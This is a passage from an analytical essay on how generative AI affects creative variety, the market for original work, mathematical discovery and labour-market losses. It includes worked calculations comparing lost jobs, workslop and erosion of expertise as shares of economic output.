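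The loss of variety is much larger when AI does all the writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain in which one contributor planned, the next wrote, and others reviewed and revised. Stories produced entirely by GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, scored 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for stories produced entirely by people. But on a scale of variety where 0 means identical stories, the AI stories scored 0.19 and the human ones 0.53. Two AI chains given the same prompt both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the daughter he lost.

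Some of the variety in the human writing came from people ignoring the instructions. One writer, asked to write about an AI gaining consciousness, described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned him into an AI waking up, and the story's creativity score rose from 3.75 to 5.75. The best compromise was to have a person write the plan and leave the rest to AI, which added variety and kept ratings high.

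### Newer models and better prompts

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas for products for students costing under $50. The human ideas came from a business school class in 2021, before chatbots were common. A higher score in the table means more varied ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Business students | 0.77 |
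| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, told to answer as various random people | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 0.76 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 (2025) | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.59 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each of many separate sessions | 0.45 |

The better models' ideas are nearly as varied as the students', but newer models don't always produce more varied ideas. For example, o3-mini kept proposing desk organisers. The last row is the most worrying because it resembles what happens when many people each ask a chatbot for one idea. It probably exaggerates the problem, since every session used the same prompt and real users would describe their own circumstances.

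Making AI-written stories more varied has been harder. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories from ten models, including leading ones, were more alike than human stories, and that neither adding randomness nor telling the models what to avoid helped much. Pooling ideas from different models may not always increase variety either. In *IDEAFix* (2026), creative prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still converged on digital technology. Terwiesch and colleagues asked for physical products, which may have ruled out the most obvious answer, an app. Giving the AI varied personas reduced sameness in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), although part of that study was too small to be conclusive.

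Research reviewed in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) most often attributes the sameness to post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model to give the kind of answers they want. If so, developers could reduce it by changing which answers they reward. People also copy each other without AI. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) cites design contests in which entrants who could see the leading entries produced better but less original work than those who couldn't.

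### What variety is worth

A company looking for a new product needs one excellent idea and can throw the rest away. Suppose its staff think of 100 ideas whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of them will score 2.51. Now suppose AI raises the average by 0.3 but cuts the spread by 20 percent. The expected best idea is

0.3 + 0.8 × 2.51 = 2.31

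Although the typical idea has improved, the best one has got worse. But AI ideas cost almost nothing, so the company can ask for 1,000. The best of 1,000 ideas drawn from the original curve has an expected score of 3.24, so the best of 1,000 AI ideas has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.89. A little over 200 AI ideas would be enough to match the staff.

Terwiesch and colleagues didn't find the cut in spread assumed above. Their AI ideas were more alike in subject than the students' ideas, but varied about as much in quality. When potential customers rated 200 ideas from each source, AI supplied 35 of the top 40. If the spread stays the same, the best of 100 AI ideas scores 2.81. Because AI raises the average, the best of 45 different ideas still scores about 2.5, so the company would do as well as with its staff even if more than half of the 100 were duplicates.

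Customers also tended not to want the students' most distinctive ideas. AI may still have missed valuable ideas, because people may struggle to say whether they would buy something unlike anything they have seen.

A loss could still appear across a whole industry. The next table assumes that ten companies collect 100 ideas each and that AI raises the average by 0.3 without changing the spread.

| | Best idea at one company | Best idea at any of the ten |
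|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| AI gives each company different ideas | 2.81 | 3.54 |
| AI gives every company the same 100 ideas | 2.81 | 2.81 |

In the last row, every company has a better idea than its own staff would have found, so each has reason to use AI, but the best product on the market is worse than before. This is an externality, and Doshi and Hauser describe their story results as a similar social dilemma. Companies do have a reason to avoid similar ideas, because ten firms that launch the same desk organiser have to share customers. One remedy is to start from problems that people have noticed. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o the students' problems and asked for new solutions, variety rose from 0.68 to 0.74.

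Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. A manager who chose at random could expect only average quality, so she would benefit from AI raising the average even if it also cut the spread. De Freitas and colleagues warn that evaluators tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas, especially when they have many to read, and may overrate fluently written ones. The danger from fluent writing looks small for simple products, because when Terwiesch and colleagues had AI rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, customers were no more likely to say they would buy them.

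### Whether slow, original work still pays

Even if AI can produce varied ideas, people may stop producing original work if nobody pays extra for it. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that buyers will check whether work reflects years of learning only if

reliability of the check × extra value of the better work > cost of the check

Suppose half the essays a magazine buys take months of reporting and are worth $1,500 each to it, while the other half take a day to write and are worth $500 each. Checking an essay takes $200 of an editor's time, which is worthwhile if the check is more than 20 percent reliable, where 100 percent means it always tells the two kinds apart. If AI makes the quick essays look so well researched that reliability falls to 10 percent, the editor stops checking and pays everyone the average value, $1,000.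 A reporter whose essay costs her $1,200 to produce then gives up, and essays become another market for lemons, in which poor work drives out good.

Cao's best evidence is about scientific research. The number of papers that use a large American health database to test one possible cause of disease at a time rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available, and hundreds of these papers examined the same pairs of variables. Investigators also examined 300 submissions to a leading AI conference and found that at least 50 contained invented references, which three to five reviewers per paper had missed. This is good evidence that the volume of papers can overwhelm checking, but it doesn't show that careful researchers are leaving.

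Cao cites platform rules instead of sales figures for books, images and music. YouTube and Spotify don't penalise creators for disclosing that they used AI. These policies show how the platforms treat AI work, but not what audiences choose or how many writers and musicians have given up.

Comparing sites that clearly label AI work with sites that don't would test Cao's claim directly. If Cao is right, human creators should keep more of their income on the sites with labels. If they lose just as much on both, buyers can tell the difference and prefer something cheaper. The cause would then be ordinary competition, and better labelling wouldn't help the creators.

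A reader who can't tell a thriller written slowly from one written quickly, and enjoys both, probably loses nothing if only the quick one gets written. But if the slower book would have started a new genre, later writers and readers lose out. Its author could not have charged them for that benefit, so a society could end up with too few original books even if every reader was satisfied.

Checking can also recover. Cao reports that in 2025 AI wrote about a fifth of the security reports sent to cURL, a widely used piece of free software, while the share of all reports that were valid fell to about 5 percent. cURL's maintainer considered ending cash rewards for reports. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 AI was involved in most of the increase in security flaws disclosed in cURL. Because programmers can test whether a flaw is real, they could benefit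 once the reports improved.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has changed much more. Early in 2026, AI had helped with "minor longstanding problems", according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

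djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025. Often-mentioned problems aren't necessarily the most important ones, but a different ranking would hardly make a change of this size disappear. Yaraghi's warning that fundamental discoveries will eventually slow down looks doubtful here, at least if discoveries by machines count.

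Counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single exception, made up about a fifth of AI's mathematical results in two counts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts their share in OpenAI's release at 21 percent. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against one version of the common claim that AI only recombines known ideas. If recombining meant searching through many cases, most of AI's results should be counterexamples.

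Some of the work combines existing methods. One of the most important October papers, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, made two known techniques compatible. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" and noted that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks themselves.

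Other results are harder to describe as recombination. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In messages reprinted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said the AI proof relied on "a completely new bizarre code". The claim that AI only recombines ideas therefore doesn't limit what it can discover, because either AI does more than recombine or recombining is enough to solve problems that defeated experts for decades.

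### Where nobody can check the answer

OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. Its failures on the other 90 percent did little harm, because a proof can be checked. For 42 percent of the solved problems, the release included a complete proof that a computer can verify.

Now suppose AI proposes 4,000 business strategies, of which 372 would work, and an experienced manager judges each one correctly nine times out of ten. She approves 335 good strategies and 363 bad ones, so slightly more than half of those she approves would fail. Finding out which ones work may take five years and a great deal of money. Even if AI is as inventive in business as in mathematics, the company benefits much less from it.

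The success in mathematics should therefore carry over first to work that can be tested quickly and easily, such as finding security flaws. Acemoglu and colleagues had the same kind of work in mind when they let machines add to general knowledge in their model. Product ideas fall in between, since a customer survey is an easy but imperfect test. For history, management or public policy, the mathematical results are weak evidence either way.

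Even in mathematics, a correct proof may take a long time to become useful knowledge. The day after OpenAI's release, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, and Moshkovitz could not read hers without AI help. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses but expected some once people understood the ideas. People can sometimes understand and use an AI result quickly. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, an AI counterexample from May 2026 gave people a technique they used a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

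People also posed most of the famous questions that AI has been answering. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that deciding which questions matter will remain a human job, because no technical test can settle what people should care about, though he accepts that AI can help explore and evaluate questions. But people need enough training to choose well, and Henry Bradford, another mathematician quoted by Proofs and Prompts, worries that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years on it.

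Sameness could matter more in the questions mathematicians choose than in their proofs. If a thousand mathematicians ask the same few models what to work on next, they may get the same suggestions, as the story writers did. Researchers could test this now by collecting new conjectures from AI and from people, having experts rate them without knowing the source, and measuring how similar the conjectures in each set are to one another. The ratings would be provisional, because mathematicians often can't tell how good a question is until they see what it leads to.

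## How large the losses are on one scale

Researchers measure the losses from AI in units that can't be added together, such as missing jobs, hours of rework and the similarity of short stories. Converting them into a share of a year's output makes them comparable, but this requires rough assumptions, so the results are illustrations, not estimates. The main assumption is that workers receive 60 percent of national income, the share Korinek and colleagues start from. Losing 1 percent of all labour would then reduce output by about 0.6 percent.

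### What the losses come to today

Irwin and Brown report 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, or 4.5 percent of the 33.4 million that the old trend implied. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put all American payroll employment at 159.3 million jobs in October. Later revisions and a weak November, described in PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), lower that total to about 159.2 million, so the missing jobs are equal to 0.94 percent of it. If they paid the private-sector average of $1,307 a week, or about $68,000 a year, they would be worth 0.94 percent of labour income and 0.57 percent of output.

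The true loss is almost certainly smaller, since AI may explain only part of the shortfall and not every missing job leaves someone out of work. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November while the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist he quotes, concludes that employers can't add many jobs because most people who want one already have one. Displaced workers may instead have given up looking, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 448,000 people in October who had stopped because they believed no jobs were available. Even if all of them were former office workers, they would account for less than a third of the missing jobs.

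Also, if AI now does the work, the economy loses only what the missing workers could have produced elsewhere. Suppose AI caused half the shortfall, a fifth of those affected are idle, and the rest have jobs in which they produce 20 percent less. The loss is then

0.94% × 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.17% of labour income

or 0.10 percent of output.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee and says 40 percent of employees are affected. That averages $893 a year per employee, or 1.3 percent of average pay. Applied to every American worker, the cost would equal 0.79 percent of output, more than the loss from the missing jobs. But the survey covered only full-time desk workers. If only the 31.9 million people in white-collar jobs bear the cost, it falls to 0.16 percent.

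The survey's figures also don't fit together well. Each incident takes just under two hours, so at the average wage of $38 an hour, a monthly cost of $186 implies about two and a half incidents. But BetterUp estimates that 15.4 percent of the work people receive is workslop, so an affected employee would receive only about 16 pieces of work a month. Most desk workers surely get more than that, so either the share is too high or the cost is too low.

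Lost trust is harder to put on the same scale. The only estimate for a whole market is the 1 percent fall in total surplus that Galdin and Silbert simulated for freelance coding jobs. If the same percentage loss applied to every white-collar job, and the surplus from a job were about equal to its pay, the total loss would be 0.2 percent of labour income, or 0.12 percent of output.

That figure could easily be several times too low. Employers in the freelance market valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability only $97 more than one at the 20th, so a wrong choice cost them far less than it would in many permanent jobs. The figure also leaves out losses from fraud and from good advice that people ignore. But real employers have found partial substitutes for written signals, which would reduce the losses.

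| Item | Share of labour income | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Missing jobs, all blamed on AI, with everyone idle | 0.94% | 0.57% |
| Missing jobs, half blamed on AI, with most people in other work | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| Workslop, white-collar workers only | 0.26% | 0.16% |
| Workslop, all workers | 1.3% | 0.79% |
| Hiring without useful written applications | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Gain: time that AI users save | 1.1% | 0.69% |

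The gain in the last row combines the 2.8 percent of hours that Danish chatbot users reported saving with the 41 percent of Americans who used generative AI for work in late 2025. Counting every saved hour as useful work is generous, but the reported savings come from 2024 tools, and newer tools may save more time.

The table has no row for bad decisions because nobody knows how often AI misleads people in ordinary work. Losses from these decisions would have to reach about $100 billion a year, or $640 per worker, to match the top row. Losses that large are conceivable, but there is no evidence of them.

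A gain of 0.69 percent over three years would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. It would be hard to see in the headline figure of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which covers the year to the third quarter of 2026 and includes every cause of growth. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably began for other reasons. The gains may be larger in some sectors. Productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), but the sector has only 1.7 percent of payroll jobs.

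Today's losses and gains are each around 1 percent of output or less, and their ranking by size depends on the assumptions. The argument that eroding expertise will harm the economy more than lost jobs therefore has to depend on future effects.

### Why the erosion argument depends on growth

If expertise fell once and then stayed there, the loss would be modest. Suppose a country has 19 percent fewer experts, experts earn a tenth of all labour income, and their replacements produce 30 percent less. The loss is 0.19 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.6 percent of labour income. That is below the upper bound on the loss from missing jobs, and it would take decades to arrive.

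A fall in the growth rate is different because it compounds. If annual growth drops from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, output after 30 years is (1.019 / 1.02)^30 = 0.971 of what it would have been, a loss of 2.9 percent. After 100 years the loss is 9.3 percent.

Whether lost expertise would slow growth at all is uncertain. It would if the missing experts were people whose methods others would have copied and improved, as in the model by Ide. His formula for the annual drag on growth, in percentage points, is

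drag = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the original growth rate (2 percent), and a is the share of entry-level tasks that firms automate. x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, which he sets at 65 percent. θ is the spread of skill among experts (0.5), and T is the length of each career stage (20 years). If firms automate 30 percent of entry-level tasks, a·x^(1/θ) is 0.3 × 0.65², or 0.127. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.873, and raising that to the power θ/T, or 0.025, gives 0.9966, so growth falls by about 0.35 percentage points. If firms automate 5 percent, it falls by about 0.05 points.

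Ide compares these drags with published forecasts of AI's one-time gains. In the larger case, output is 7 to 12 percent higher after ten years than it would have been without the automation, but 16 to 20 percent lower after a century. In the smaller case, it is about 1 percent higher after ten years and 3 to 4 percent lower after a century.

The American payroll data suggest a figure in between. Employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19 percent below that in other work, and those occupations employed 57 percent of young workers in 2022. Treating the whole gap as automated entry-level work gives a = 0.19 × 0.57 = 0.11 and a drag of 0.12 points. That is a strong assumption, because AI may have caused only part of the gap and some of those young people are learning other trades. The drag is also very sensitive to x, which is squared when θ is 0.5, so halving x cuts the drag to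 about a quarter.

Ide calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and deliberately leaves out new junior roles and any boost AI gives to innovation. If AI's discoveries added 0.1 points of growth, they would cancel a drag of the same size, and AI's recent results in mathematics make some boost plausible. He also shows that automation can speed up learning if it lets the best experts run more projects and take on more juniors in total, although he thinks the early evidence points towards displacement.

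### When slower growth costs more than lost jobs

If growth is 0.1 percentage points slower each year, the loss in the sixth year overtakes a constant loss of 0.57 percent of output from displaced jobs. But people may prefer to compare total losses over a period and give less weight to distant ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent, $103 next year is worth $100 now.

The next table gives, for each drag, the constant yearly loss that would do the same total damage if output would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. A yearly loss from job displacement does more total damage than the drag if it is larger than the figure in the cell.

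| Drag on growth (points a year) | Discount rate | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 3% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.35 | 3% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| 0.35 | 7% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 6.6% |

Over ten years, a drag of 0.1 points does slightly less damage than the upper bound for today's missing jobs, but over 30 years it does more than twice as much. If AI put one worker in 20 out of work for good, unemployment would rise to about 9 percent, just short of the range Amodei gave, and output would be 3 percent lower each year. A drag of 0.1 points does more damage than that only over a century and at the lower discount rate.

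The table assumes that the drag starts immediately, which overstates the loss from erosion. If juniors take ten years to become experts, the harm from hiring fewer of them starts about ten years later. With that delay, a drag of 0.1 points over 30 years is equivalent to a constant loss of 0.63 percent at a 3 percent discount rate, and 0.44 percent at 7 percent. The upper bound for missing jobs, 0.57 percent, falls between the two, so which loss is larger depends on the discount rate.

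The comparison may also be too unfavourable to the case for erosion, because the job losses may not last 30 years. If displaced workers found equally productive work after ten years, a loss of 0.57 percent would average only 0.21 percent over the 30 years at a 3 percent discount rate. The loss from the delayed drag would then be three times as large. Someone who expects the labour market to adjust within a decade, as it usually has, should therefore worry more about erosion than about job losses, provided the drag on growth is real.

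### Counting the same junior twice

When a firm doesn't hire a junior accountant, the economy may lose both her work this year and the expert she would have become. The two losses can be added as long as they cover different output. Suppose she earns $20,000 a year less for the rest of her career because she never learned the trade. A study of her lifetime earnings already includes that loss, so it should be counted as part of the cost of the lost job. The cost of lost expertise should then include only what others lose, such as the training she would have given juniors or the methods rivals would have copied.

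The overlap isn't complete, because expertise can suffer without any loss of jobs. In the main version of Ide's model, every junior still has a job after the automation, but the best experts need fewer juniors, so more juniors work for weaker experts and learn less. Ide cites Oyer's research showing that economists who graduated in weak academic job markets started at lower-ranked institutions and remained less productive in research. Arellano-Bover found that people who entered work in bad times got more formal education but had lower skills as adults. Neither study concerns AI, and payroll data don't yet show where the juniors that AI displaces go.

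Other items overlap as well. In BetterUp's survey, 42 percent of people who received workslop thought the sender less trustworthy. If they then spend an hour checking the sender's next report, that hour could be counted as a loss from either workslop or distrust. Similarly, part of the information sector's rising output per hour may come from the same cuts that count as lost jobs, since employment in the sector fell by about 4 percent in the year to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

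One policy could address the loss of both jobs and expertise, however the total is divided between them. If a firm hires a junior accountant because of a subsidy, the subsidy has saved a job and helped to train an expert, and its benefit is the sum of the two.

### What a lost job costs the person who loses it

A national total also doesn't show how unevenly the losses are spread. The upper-bound loss from missing jobs is $640 per worker when divided among all workers, but $68,000 a year for each person without work.

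People who lose established jobs continue to lose earnings long after they find new work. In 2011 Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that American men who lost a job of at least three years in a mass layoff lost earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. At average pay, that is about $95,000 or $190,000. Because each person loses more when many others are also looking for work, total losses grow faster than the number of layoffs.

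So far, AI seems to affect mostly people who have not yet been hired, and they probably lose less than workers who are laid off. Philip Oreopoulos and two colleagues found in 2012 that Canadian men who graduated into a typical recession earned about 9 percent less at first. The gap halved within five years and disappeared within ten. In total, they lost a little under half a year's pay. But they recovered partly by moving to better employers as the economy improved, and today's graduates may not get that chance if AI has permanently reduced the number of junior jobs.

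Workers who lose their jobs lose more than money. In 2009 Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 percent higher 20 years later. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed Germans for 15 years and found that people who had been unemployed were on average less satisfied with their lives than before, even after finding work again. Many of the Pennsylvanians had spent their careers in declining heavy industry, so the effect on a 23-year-old programmer is likely much smaller.

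Counting a dollar as more valuable to someone who has less captures some of this. Suppose one person in 100 loses half her income. If losing a given percentage of income hurts equally at any income level, that does about 1.4 times as much harm as taking 0.5 percent from all 100. Under another assumption economists use, which gives hardship somewhat more weight, it does twice as much. The upper bound for missing jobs, 0.57 percent of output, would then do as much harm as an evenly spread loss of 0.8 to 1.1 percent. That is more than the loss from the delayed drag of 0.1 points over 30 years, but less than the 1.4 percent the drag would cost at a 3 percent discount rate if it began at once.

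This weighting assumes that nobody compensates the people who lose work. A government could reduce the difference by insuring them, as the United States does for many laid-off workers through unemployment insurance. That insurance usually pays nothing to graduates who have never been hired.
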